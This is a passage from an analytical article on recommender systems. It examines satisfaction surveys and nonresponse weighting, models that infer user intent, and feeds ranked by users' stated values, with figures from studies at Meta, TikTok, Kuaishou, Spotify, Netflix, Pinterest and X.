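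The usual correction is inverse propensity weighting, which gives each answer a weight of one divided by the chance that the person would answer. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 keen users and 10,000 casual ones. Of the keen users, 3% answer and 90% of those are satisfied. Of the casual users, 1% answer and 50% are satisfied. In total, 320 of the 400 people who answer are satisfied, which gives an unweighted estimate of 80%. Weighting each keen user's answer by 1/0.03 and each casual user's by 1/0.01 makes the two groups count equally and lowers the estimate to 70%.

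On a real platform, the chance of getting a survey answer varies by user and video, so the platform has to estimate it for each pair. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one neural network to predict both the rating and whether the user would respond. They also capped the weight given to each answer, because a single answer from someone who almost never responds could otherwise dominate the training. The cap leaves some of the bias in place. In a live test, the corrected model reduced unsatisfying viewing in almost every group of users, with the largest reduction among those who rarely answer surveys. Unsatisfying viewing rose slightly among the users who answer most often.

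TikTok makes a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one survey that asks whether users liked a video and another that asks whether it is suitable for the platform. For the quarter of cases where the user was least likely to respond, weighting raised the satisfaction model's AUC from 0.71 to 0.855. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

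Weighting can correct only for differences captured in the model's inputs. In the invented example, the 100 casual users who answered stand in for the 9,900 who didn't. If unhappy casual users are less likely to respond than happy ones, 70% is still too high. Weighting also doesn't help with people who tap any answer to dismiss the question, a problem Yu and colleagues leave to future work.

### Predicting the missing answers

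Meta (2026) describes Facebook's proxy model for short videos, the User True Interest Survey model. Facebook asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, weights them for nonresponse, and converts each to a yes or no.

A few thousand survey answers are too few to train a large model from scratch, so the survey model builds on Facebook's main ranking model, which has already learned from its logs to predict what users will do. The survey model is a small model that takes those predictions as inputs, along with some features of the user and the video. It only has to learn how predicted behaviour relates to the answers. For example, it might learn that a long predicted viewing time is weaker evidence of a positive answer when the predicted chance of a like is low.

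Meta compared the model's predictions with those of its earlier rules for guessing users' interests:

| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of videos classified correctly) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (share of predicted matches that users called matches) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (share of users' matches that the system found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

According to users, more than half of the videos that the earlier rules classed as matching their interests didn't match them, and more than a third of the survey model's picks still don't.

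Other platforms have had the same difficulty. One told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Several said that a single model's performance could differ between subjects, such as cats and politics. Weak predictions can still improve a feed, because a slight advantage on each video adds up over hundreds of them, but they are a poor guide to how one person felt about one video.

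Using behaviour to predict answers also limits what the proxy can learn. If two clips get the same clicks, likes and viewing time, but people regret watching only one of them, the model needs other information, such as the topic, to tell them apart. Kuaishou users who said they were satisfied with a video had also engaged with it more than usual, which Li and colleagues present as a sign of validity. This suggests the answers aren't random, but a platform gains less by asking when the answers closely follow behaviour.

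Kuaishou trains its ranking model directly on survey answers, without a separate proxy, and keeps updating it as new answers arrive. Views far outnumber answers, so the answers would have little effect in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which behavioural data can't change. This part of the model learns to score videos from the survey alone, and passes what it has learned to the main part. An extra training step uses pairs of videos in which one got a better answer, and trains the main part to score that video higher than the other by a wider margin than the survey part does.

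Li and colleagues tested this for seven days on 5.1% of traffic in two parts of the app. "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.929% in one and 0.531% in the other, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Time in the app also rose, by about 0.4% and 0.3%, so higher satisfaction didn't require less use, at least over a week.

### From predicted answer to ranking score

The simplest way to use the predictions is to add them to the weighted sum. For each survey answer, such as "I don't like it", TikTok's ranking score includes the predicted chance that the user would give that answer, multiplied by a weight. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

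Bakhshi and colleagues change the score only when the model is fairly confident. Their survey asks how likely users are to return to the platform for more posts like the one they have just seen. The proxy model estimates p, the chance that a user would answer "likely" or "very likely" rather than "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The researchers left neutral answers out of the training because they made the predictions worse. The new score is:

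final score = base score + boost − demotion

boost = α if p > 0.76, otherwise 0

demotion = β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38, otherwise 0

α and β set the size of the changes. Suppose α is 0.05 and β is 0.5, and the ramen clip and the dumpling video have base scores of 0.35 and 0.25, as in the earlier example. If p is 0.18 for the ramen clip, its demotion is 0.5 × (0.38 − 0.18) = 0.10, which lowers its score to 0.25. If p is 0.80 for the dumpling video, its score rises to 0.30 and it takes the top slot.

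The researchers chose 0.76 because about 80% of the predictions above it were correct, and 0.38 because about 60% of the predictions below it were correct. So roughly one boost in five and two demotions in five go to the wrong video. Mistaken demotions do less damage than that rate suggests, because a video just below 0.38 loses almost nothing. The boost, however, is the same for a video at 0.77 as for one at 0.99.

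Facebook also gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted interest match and demotes those with a low one. It uses the predictions in retrieval too, to build a profile of each user's interests and find more candidates that fit it. This matters for niche videos, because the final ranking can't promote a video that retrieval left out.

Meta tested the User True Interest Survey model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, a very large gain for a live test, and violations of the content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure. The survey results are the most useful for judging what users wanted, because they come from people who had seen the new feed. They show that a model trained on a sample of survey answers also improved ratings of real feeds. But Meta trained the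 model on the same question, so the results don't show whether a closer match to people's interests benefited them.

### Which question to ask

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three survey questions in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025: the interest question that Facebook's model uses, "Was this video worth your time?", and the question about returning. Meta ran the surveys separately under the same conditions.

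The researchers then tested whether an answer helped predict if the person would return the next day, which they defined as watching more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model already used 28 days of each user's history, the same day's activity, and details of the video and the user.

| Information used | Answers | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
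| Baseline only | none | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| + matches your interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| + worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| + likely to return | 63,708 | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. It helped most with users who had little past behaviour to learn from. For them, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

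As expected, the question about returning is the best predictor of returning. But a single answer about a single video adds surprisingly much to a month of history, possibly because people are partly answering about the app. Someone who opens it every morning may say "very likely" after almost any video. That answer would help predict who comes back, but wouldn't help the platform decide which video to show that person. Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight users before the survey and found that most understood the question as intended and could distinguish it from the other two. This is somewhat reassuring, though the group was very small.

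Even a user who answers this question carefully is predicting his behaviour, not judging whether the clip benefits him. The cook might honestly say that the ramen clip matched his interests a great deal, that it was barely worth his time, and that he is likely to return for more like it, because he knows his habits at half past one in the morning. If the proxy learned to predict that last answer, p might be 0.80 for the ramen clip, and its score would rise to 0.40 instead of falling to 0.25. The system would then show users who foresee their own lapses more of what tempts them.

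The comparison therefore doesn't show that "worth your time" is the worse question. Answers to it didn't predict whether people returned, but it's unclear whether returning shows that they benefited. A question can also be useful for ranking even if its answers don't predict return. Answers to the interest question didn't predict it either, yet Meta reports that ranking by predicted answers to that question raised retention on Facebook. Both results can be true, because one person's opinion of one video may barely help predict whether they return the next day, while a change to every video in the feed has many chances to influence whether they do.

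"Worth your time" has a different weakness, according to the workshop. It sets a low bar, so most answers cluster at the top of the scale and don't separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube has dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives in a survey, with options from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Several participants had found large differences between asking whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry.

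This sensitivity lets platforms choose a question because of the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can experiment until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers agreed with its other measures of misinformation. A company could similarly pick questions by how well their answers predict retention, but its surveys would then measure what its logs already measure.

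### Short tests and broader measures

Bakhshi and colleagues tested their boosts and demotions on live users for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. Likes rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints fell more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" responses down 2.6%. The method seems better at removing videos that people object to than at finding ones that bring them back.

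Both this study and the account of the User True Interest Survey come from Meta, and outsiders can't repeat the tests. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Long-Term User Value", but Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week experiment don't establish long-term value.

A two-week test can be too short to show even whether a change's long-term effect is positive or negative. Cunningham and colleagues collected examples involving quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer, for instance as clickbait or spam. Facebook removed several of these scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years it was less active overall. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose above that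 of the comparison group within three months.

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention. Other survey models weren't, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. In early 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this association. Meta's two accounts have since provided some evidence, but only for short periods or without figures.

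Survey predictions also overlap with other signals. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Conversely, when Facebook used taps on the "x" that hides a post to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%. On most platforms only a few percent of users touch such controls, so these taps, like survey answers, are useful mainly for training a model that predicts them for everyone else.

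Platforms don't always follow survey answers. YouTube doesn't want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even though it says some viewers would report being very satisfied with them. For news and science, it relies on human evaluators to judge how trustworthy a source is, and their scores can override both satisfaction and engagement. Satisfaction still counts for most other videos. In 2025, YouTube's Todd Beaupré told an interviewer that the company wants to know how viewers "feel about the time they're spending", according to Search Engine Journal.

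How people feel about a platform as a whole is much harder to change than their answers about single posts. In 2018 Facebook reworked its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". In one test, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues warn against concluding that ranking has no effect on well-being, partly because experiments on individual viewers miss how publishers change what they make when the ranking changes. One platform at the workshop recommended asking people about their last session, as a compromise between asking about a single post and asking about their lives.

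## Intent, or what the user is trying to do now

Intent is what a user is trying to do in the current session, such as learn, relax or buy a gift. It can change even when the user's tastes don't. A cook who gives a broth lesson five stars on Saturday may have no use for it when he is trying to fall asleep. Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's product chief, made a similar distinction between "what's right for me" and "what's right for me in this moment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Aims to Use AI to Help Viewers Manage Content Overload* (2026).

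*A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) reviewed 85 papers and found that few define "intent". It reserves the term for a user's short-term motivations, which excludes both lasting preferences, such as a taste for ramen, and context, meaning outside circumstances such as the time, place or device. Context is often evidence of intent, but one person on an early train may want the news while another wants to sleep. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that adjusts the mix of music and podcasts to the context, but leaves predicting intent to future work. Meta's survey question about returning for more posts concerns intention in another sense, because users answer it by predicting their later behaviour.

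In an example from Pinterest, quoted by Social Media Today, the user's interest is summer dresses, the intent is to find out which ones are in fashion, and the context is that the user is ready to buy. By Jannach and Zanker's definition, being ready to buy is a state of mind, so it belongs with intent rather than context.

The distinction between intent and taste seems to matter in practice. *Long-Term Embeddings for Balanced Personalization* (2026) reports a live test in 25 markets, in which a shopping service gave its ranking model a summary of each customer's long-term style. The summary mattered more when people were browsing than when they were searching. Someone who searches for "black rain boots" has already told the shop what they want.

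### Gifts, children, illness and boredom

Suppose a woman buys a rattle for a friend's baby. The purchase is good evidence of what she wanted that day, but not of what she will want next week. A recommender that treats it as a lasting interest will keep showing her baby clothes. But a new parent's first purchase can look the same in the log, so the system may have to wait for more behaviour or ask the user.

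When a child watches cartoons on a parent's account, the log mixes two people's tastes and intents. A model might treat "cartoons after school" as one of the parent's intents and still recommend the right cartoons. But it would be wrong about the parent, and it would fail to recommend cartoons if the child was home ill one morning.

Someone who has just been diagnosed with an illness may read about it every day for a month. This is an intent even though it lasts for many sessions, because, unlike a preference, it ends when the person has learned what they need. The same person may open the app one evening to forget about the illness, and then they won't want more articles about it.

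Users who open an app with no aim are the hardest case. Some researchers count "passing time" as an intent, but almost any item suits it, so it barely narrows down what to recommend. *Beyond the past* (2025), a study of the music service Deezer, leaves out tracks that the service suggested, on the grounds that passive listening is less reliable evidence of intent. This makes the data cleaner but removes much of what aimless listeners do. A model that has to infer an intent for every user will still assign one to these users, based on whatever they happened to tap first.

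### Categories from user research

One way to model intent is to find out why people use a particular app and list the reasons. *User Intents and Satisfaction with Slate Recommendations* (Lalmas and Mehrotra, 2021) describes such a study at Spotify. As Jannach and Zanker summarise it, the researchers interviewed 12 users and identified six intents, including finding background music, discovering new music and getting quickly to a playlist. They then showed a survey to three million users, asking why they had opened the app that day and how satisfied they were with the home screen. More than 100,000 people, or about 3%, answered, and their responses included some intents that the interviews had missed.

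Knowing the intent made the researchers' predictions of satisfaction more accurate, because the same behaviour can mean different things. Someone who leaves the home screen after ten seconds may have found their playlist or given up looking for something new. Bénédict, Odijk and de Rijke (2023), who repeated the study on a video service, give the example of a person who browses and plays nothing. That person may have been choosing a film for the family to watch that evening, even though the session looks like a failure.

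A platform can ask users about a named category of intent. But each app needs its own research, and the platform still has to guess the intent of everyone it doesn't ask.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

The guess usually combines what the system expected beforehand with what the user has just done. In an invented example, the cook wants either to learn or to unwind. On a Saturday afternoon the chance that he wants to learn is 40%, and at half past one in the morning it is 10%. He taps on a video about broth. People who want to learn tap on it 60% of the time, and people who want to unwind 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance on Saturday that he wants to learn is now:

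0.4 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.67

The system can next recommend a broth lesson or a quiet video of a man folding dumplings. Suppose that the cook would finish the lesson 50% of the time if he wanted to learn and 10% if he wanted to unwind. For the dumplings, the figures are 20% and 40%. Weighting these by the chance of each intent gives:

| | Saturday, before the tap | Saturday, after | Night, before the tap | Night, after |
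|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to learn | 40% | 67% | 10% | 25% |
| Would finish the lesson | 26% | 37% | 14% | 20% |
| Would finish the dumplings | 32% | 27% | 38% | 35% |

On both occasions, the tap triples the odds that he wants to learn. This moves the lesson to the top on Saturday, but the dumplings stay at the top at night.

Chang, Karatzoglou and colleagues (2022), in *Latent User Intent Modeling for Sequential Recommenders*, use the same kind of reasoning without naming any intents. They argue that people's aims in a feed are often subconscious and too varied to list. Their model treats intent as a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes, and assumes this sequence:

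1. The user's past behaviour and context, x, give clues to an intent. They include the number of clicks and searches in the past 15 minutes, the time of day and the device.
2. The intent, z, is a list of numbers with no labels attached.
3. The intent produces the user's behaviour over the next 15 minutes, y. Once z is known, x provides no further information about y.

The model learns z with three neural networks. The prior network guesses z from x alone. The encoder, which the model needs only in training, guesses z from both x and y, so it has the benefit of hindsight. The decoder then tries to reconstruct y from the encoder's guess. Training maximises:

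E[log p(y|z)] − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z|x))

The term before the minus sign is higher when the decoder reconstructs the user's next actions well. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's estimate, q, is from the prior network's estimate, p. Subtracting it pushes the model towards intents that are predictable from x. When a user makes a request, the prior network supplies a z, and the recommender combines this with the user's history to retrieve items.

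Chang and colleagues found that the gap between the two guesses was larger when users tried a new topic, or started or stopped searching, so z tracks changes in behaviour. In a three-week live test on a Google platform with billions of users, the model raised "overall enjoyment" by 0.07% and the number of topics people engaged with by 0.10%. Jannach and Zanker point out that the paper doesn't explain how Google measured enjoyment.

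*IntentRec*, by Oh, Feng and colleagues at Netflix (2024), uses labels already in the log to define intent as a mixture of the type of action (one of 11, such as continuing a series or discovering something new), the genre, whether the title is a film or a show, and how long ago it came out. The model predicts these labels and passes the predictions to a second network, which predicts the next title. On old logs, it was 7.4% more accurate than the best competing model. Predicting the labels without passing them on made almost no difference to accuracy.

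### Separating intent from taste

Other methods try to separate intent from preference in a user's history, which researchers call disentangling. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference or Intent?*, give the example of Alice, who picks a comedy to celebrate a holiday although she would rate a certain tragedy higher. If she gives the comedy two stars, an ordinary system takes this as a sign to avoid similar films. Their method counts the same rating as evidence that she intended to watch comedies but didn't like that one.

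The method starts with a table of which items each user rated, ignoring the scores. From this it learns groups of items that users tend to choose together, and estimates how much of each user's activity belongs to each group. It then divides each user's ratings among the groups and learns the user's tastes within each one.

To support the idea, Wang and colleagues trained four existing algorithms on three datasets, with and without the items that users had rated poorly. Including those items made all four algorithms better at finding items that people would rate highly. This fits their theory, but the improvement could also come from having more training data. Their "intent" is an interest in a group of items, computed once from a user's whole history, so it could show that Alice often watches comedies but not that today is a holiday.

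Models of this type have a poor record when other researchers test them. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, selected 13 papers from leading conferences and journals and could get the code running for only five. When they properly tuned older, simpler methods, at least one of these beat each of the five models. One model took almost 33 hours to train on a fashion dataset and was less accurate than a nearest-neighbour method that took under three minutes. The results suggest that the published gains owed a lot to weak comparisons, but they come from tests on old logs, so they don't show that intent is useless to a live recommender.

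### Systems in use

Pinterest uses predicted shopping intent to decide when to fetch products to show. In *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied the page that appears when someone taps on a Pin, an image that users can save. On a small share of traffic, the system decided at random whether to fetch products. Fetching them raised saves of products by 32% but lowered saves overall by 2.65%, so products seemed to get in the way of people who hadn't come to shop.

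The researchers trained a model on this data to predict, for each request, how likely the user is to shop if the system fetches products. The system fetches them only if the prediction is above a threshold. The best live version fetched products about 40% less often. Saves on the page rose by 1.10%, with no significant change in shopping sessions across the site. A more aggressive version cut fetching by up to 85%, again without a significant change in shopping sessions. Saving a Pin is a deliberate act, so the rise in saves is better evidence that users were well served than extra viewing time would be.

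The model's "intent" is still a forecast of shopping behaviour. Hou and colleagues also tried to predict how much difference the products would make, which is closer to predicting whether the user needs them, but the estimates were too noisy to rely on in production.

Spotify's GLIDE is a language model that recommends podcasts. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (D'Amico, De Nadai et al., 2026) notes that the same listener may want news on the way to work, something short between meetings and a longer discussion at home. The model receives the listener's recent episodes, a summary of their long-term tastes and an instruction to recommend either a familiar or an unfamiliar show. In live tests with millions of users, it increased listening to shows outside people's habits by up to 5.4% and discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. Spotify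 chooses the instruction, although a request in the listener's own words could be used instead. The tests therefore show that the model can help listeners discover shows when instructed to, but they don't show whether it can recognise when a listener wants something new.

### Do inferred intents match users' aims?

Most systems that infer intent never check the inference with a user. *Intent Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2022), which finds intents by clustering sequences of behaviour, acknowledges that "we have no labelling data for intents". Companies tend to judge these models by business results. *GateDiffInt* (2026) reports that a multi-intent model raised the value of sales by 1.13% in a 14-day test on a large shopping feed. *PAIR* (2026) takes a 7.5% rise in click-through rate at LinkedIn as a sign that the recommendations "better match user intent". Treating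 clicks as evidence of intent brings back the assumption of revealed preference, which intent models were supposed to improve on.

How the model defines intent is a more basic problem than the choice of success measure. Chang and colleagues' z is whatever best predicts the next 15 minutes. If a tired man reliably watches twenty more clips after seeing one of a shouting chef, the model will learn an "intent" that leads to shouting chefs, even though he is trying to get to sleep. Oh and colleagues discuss a Netflix user who wanted a film but "got drawn to the latest TV show", and they treat this as a legitimate shift in preference. The user could also have given in to temptation, and the log would look the same either way.

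Oh and colleagues examined what their model had learned by sorting users into ten clusters, looking at a few accounts from each and giving the clusters names such as "rewatchers". They concluded that the inferred intents were accurate, but they had inferred the intents from behaviour and checked them only against behaviour. One cluster consisted of fans of anime and children's shows, and it is impossible to tell from the logs how many of those accounts belonged to parents.

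Jannach and Zanker warn that "we cannot be sure" that the extra parameters in such models represent intent. The models may do better simply because they are larger. There is some evidence that they do capture intent, since the number of latent intents that works best is usually similar to the number that user research finds, roughly 4 to 16. But similar numbers don't show that the intents themselves are the same.

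To check its intent model properly, a platform would ask a random sample of users what they had come to do, before the feed could influence them, and would include "nothing in particular" among the answers. It could then test whether the model predicts those answers better than always guessing the most common one. After the session, it would ask users whether they had done what they came to do. Finally, it would randomly assign users to a feed with or without the intent model and compare how many in each group succeeded.

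In the Spotify and video studies, researchers asked people about their intent and matched the answers to logs. They found that stated intents help explain satisfaction, but they didn't test whether the clusters in latent models correspond to those intents. Jannach and Zanker found no paper that compared the performance of the two approaches. Yang and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 99 podcast listeners, who listened and subscribed more when the app used their stated "intents", but these were topics they wanted to hear about, which are closer to stated preferences.

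Of the studies Jannach and Zanker describe, one of a Chinese shopping site by Shi and colleagues comes closest to a full check. They surveyed shoppers about their intents, such as comparing products or looking for ideas, and used the answers to train a model that predicts intent from behaviour. The site then switched between recommendation algorithms according to the predicted intent. Over three months, clicks, purchases and time spent on the recommendations were all higher than with a similar system that ignored intent. But the field test measured shoppers' behaviour, which can't show whether those who came to compare products left with a clearer idea of which one to buy.

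## Ranking by the values users hold

A cook's intent can change between lunch and bedtime, but his values last for years and apply beyond videos. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory underlies most research on value-based feeds, defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as "guiding principles in the life of a person or group". People judge what is good by their values and feel strongly about them. In an example from the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), people who value independence discuss it passionately and despair when they can't protect it.

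Norms and attitudes are narrower than values because they usually concern specific actions, objects or situations (Schwartz, 2022). "Don't mock a beginner's cooking in public" is a norm, while kindness is a value that matters at work, at home and online. Preferences are narrower too, because they compare particular options. The cook's values may give him a reason to prefer a patient lesson to the ramen clip, but they don't determine his preference, since he can value kindness and still enjoy watching a rude chef.

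### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz's original theory had ten values, drawn from a questionnaire that 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries filled in. The current version has 19. They are listed here under simplified names that researchers wrote for social media users:

| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |
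| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |

"Conservation" here means keeping things stable, not protecting nature. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports evidence for the theory from 82 countries. Individuals differ a lot in how they rank the values, but the average rankings for most social groups are similar.

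Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and equality, have similar motives behind them. Acting on one value often gets in the way of acting on those on the opposite side. A manager who wants to outshine her colleagues will find it harder to look after them, and someone who follows family tradition has less room to rethink everything. A person can hold two opposing values but will sometimes have to choose between them. Ranking a feed involves the same choice, because only so many items fit near the top.

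### From values to a ranking

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that ranks posts on X by these values. It works in three steps:

1. A large language model, GPT-4o, reads each post, including any images, and labels how strongly it supports each of the 19 values, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly).
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more). The weights can come from a questionnaire or from sliders.
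3. The system multiplies each label by the user's weight for that value and adds up the results. The post with the highest total goes first, and tied posts stay in X's order.

Suppose that the cook sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and power to −0.5, and leaves the rest at 0. With invented labels, three videos would score as follows:

| Video | Caring | Tradition | Power | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
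| A grandmother teaches a beginner to make broth | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A man folds dumplings the way his family always has | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| A chef ridicules a beginner's ramen | 0 | 2 | 5 | −1.5 |

The lesson's score is 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 6. The ramen clip comes last. If the cook instead gave tradition a weight of 1 and caring 0.25, the dumplings would score 5.25 and the lesson 5, so the dumplings would move to the top.

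Because the score adds up the values, one value can make up for another. If the rude chef also announced free meals for the homeless, a caring label of 6 would raise the clip's score to 4.5 under the cook's original weights, putting it above the dumplings. The cook also can't ask for caring only in posts about politics, because each weight applies to everything in the feed.

The labels also don't distinguish posts that oppose a value from posts unrelated to it. A post that attacks tradition gets a 0 for tradition, the same as a post about football. Lowering the weight on tradition therefore removes posts that support it but doesn't bring in any that criticise it.

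### People see different values in the same post

The ranking depends on the labels, which are matters of interpretation. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared their model's labels with human ratings of about 4,500 posts, each rated by at least four people. The model's labels were on average 0.95 points away from the mean human rating, slightly closer than an individual rater, who was on average 1.07 points away from the mean of the others.

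But the average hides a lot of disagreement. For *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 posts from real X feeds. One post read "Not all disabilities are visible!" Everyone who rated it saw equality in it and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Some read it as a reminder not to judge others too quickly.

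For each post, the researchers compared how two people ranked the 19 values, using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The average was 0.201. Agreement between a person and GPT-4o was lower, at 0.165. These figures exaggerate the disagreement because most posts express few values and a small change in one rating can change the order considerably, so they are more useful for comparing methods than for measuring agreement.

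Training the model on posts that raters had agreed about raised its agreement with individuals to 0.294. Adding each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, which asked how strongly they saw a given value in a given post, raised it to 0.334, higher than people's agreement with one another. A personal feed needs labels fitted to the individual, since the cook cares whether a video looks kind to him rather than to the average American. People also seem to read their own values into posts. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and novelty, how much someone held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

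Labels may be less accurate for readers from other cultures. Suppose a woman posts that she has turned down a job abroad to live near her parents. Some readers would see caring and tradition, and others would see someone giving up her independence. Language models tend to reflect values common in Western countries, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their model may apply labels for those values too often. They say this would be hard to detect because no objectively correct labels exist. Schwartz's evidence from 82 countries doesn't resolve the problem, because it concerns the values people hold, while the tests of the labels used American raters. Calibration questions might help, since they start from the reader's own judgements, but they also need testing outside the United States.

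### Can people recognise their own feed?

In two experiments with American X users, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could pick out the feed ranked by their own values. If the labels were mostly noise, or people misunderstood the values, that feed would look no different to them from any other.

In the first, 141 people answered a 57-question survey that measures how much a person prioritises each value. The researchers then collected about 270 posts at a time from each person's algorithmic "For You" feed on X and made two feeds of 20 posts. One had the posts that most strongly expressed one of the person's top values, and the other had the posts that X ranked highest. Participants saw the two feeds side by side, without labels, and said which contained more of that value. They did this for four values and were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

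Some values were much easier to spot than others. People picked the right feed 89.7% of the time for caring but only 62% for independent actions. For respect, which the theory defines as avoiding upsetting or harming others, they did no better than chance, although only 17 people took that test. Respect may be hard to spot because it often means not posting something.

The second experiment gave 250 people sliders so they could choose the weights themselves and watch the feed change. The researchers randomly assigned each person a limit of one to five sliders, or let them move all 19. On new batches of posts, people who had moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved more than one. Beyond that, moving more sliders made no clear difference.

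These percentages overstate how often people recognised the feed, because they include lucky guesses. If people who couldn't tell the feeds apart guessed at random, a score of 72.6% would mean that people recognised the feed about 45% of the time, and 61.5% would mean about 23%. So the system does respond to what people ask for, but someone who cares about several values often won't be able to tell.

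People who can recognise their feed are not necessarily better off with it. A man could set power to 1, correctly identify the resulting feed, and still wish he had never asked for it. The researchers chose recognition to test whether the weights had a meaningful effect, not whether people benefited, and each participant used the system in a single session. Finding out whether people benefit would take a longer trial that let them switch between feeds and later asked which one had served them better.

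### How different is the order?

The researchers also compared the value-ranked order with X's own using Kendall's tau, which is the share of post pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranges from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical. Suppose that X would show the ramen clip first, then the dumplings, then the lesson. The cook's first set of weights reverses every pair, for a tau of −1. His second set puts the dumplings first, then the lesson, then the ramen clip. That keeps one pair in order and reverses two, for a tau of −0.33.

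Across 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.06. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Correlations for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. A tau near zero isn't enough on its own to support that conclusion, since sorting the posts alphabetically would also produce one. It shows that ranking by values changes the feed a lot, but not that the change is an improvement. It also covers only the order of posts that X had already selected, and that selection may have suited people's values better or worse than the order did.

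The values survey gives better evidence that the weights were meaningful to the people who set them. For 44 of the 47 people, the weights correlated positively with their survey answers. The average correlation was 0.39, though, so people didn't simply ask for posts that expressed the values they held.

The researchers interviewed another 13 people as they used the sliders, and the interviews suggest why. One valued nature but turned that slider down, because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it". Another turned achievement up to get posts about AI. The values people live by can therefore differ from the values they want posts to express, so a platform that took its weights directly from a personality questionnaire would get some of them wrong.

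### What X's algorithm amplifies

A study of 715 American X users gives more direct evidence of whether engagement-based ranking goes against people's values. In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues collected each user's "For You" feed and posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers labelled the values in the posts, estimated how much each value raised or lowered a post's chance of promotion to the feed, and compared these estimates with the users' answers to a values survey.

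Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well. The correlation between how a user ranked the values and how often each value appeared in those posts was 0.302 on average. The correlation between the user's ranking and what the algorithm amplified was −0.150, where −1 would be a perfect mismatch. So among posts from accounts people followed, X had a weak tendency to amplify those that fitted their values less well.

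The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041). A preregistered replication found −0.199 for Democrats and a slightly positive 0.037 for Republicans, so the party difference replicated but the mismatch for Republicans did not. Democrats also underestimated the mismatch. When asked which values the algorithm amplified, they gave answers that correlated slightly positively with their own values (0.031).

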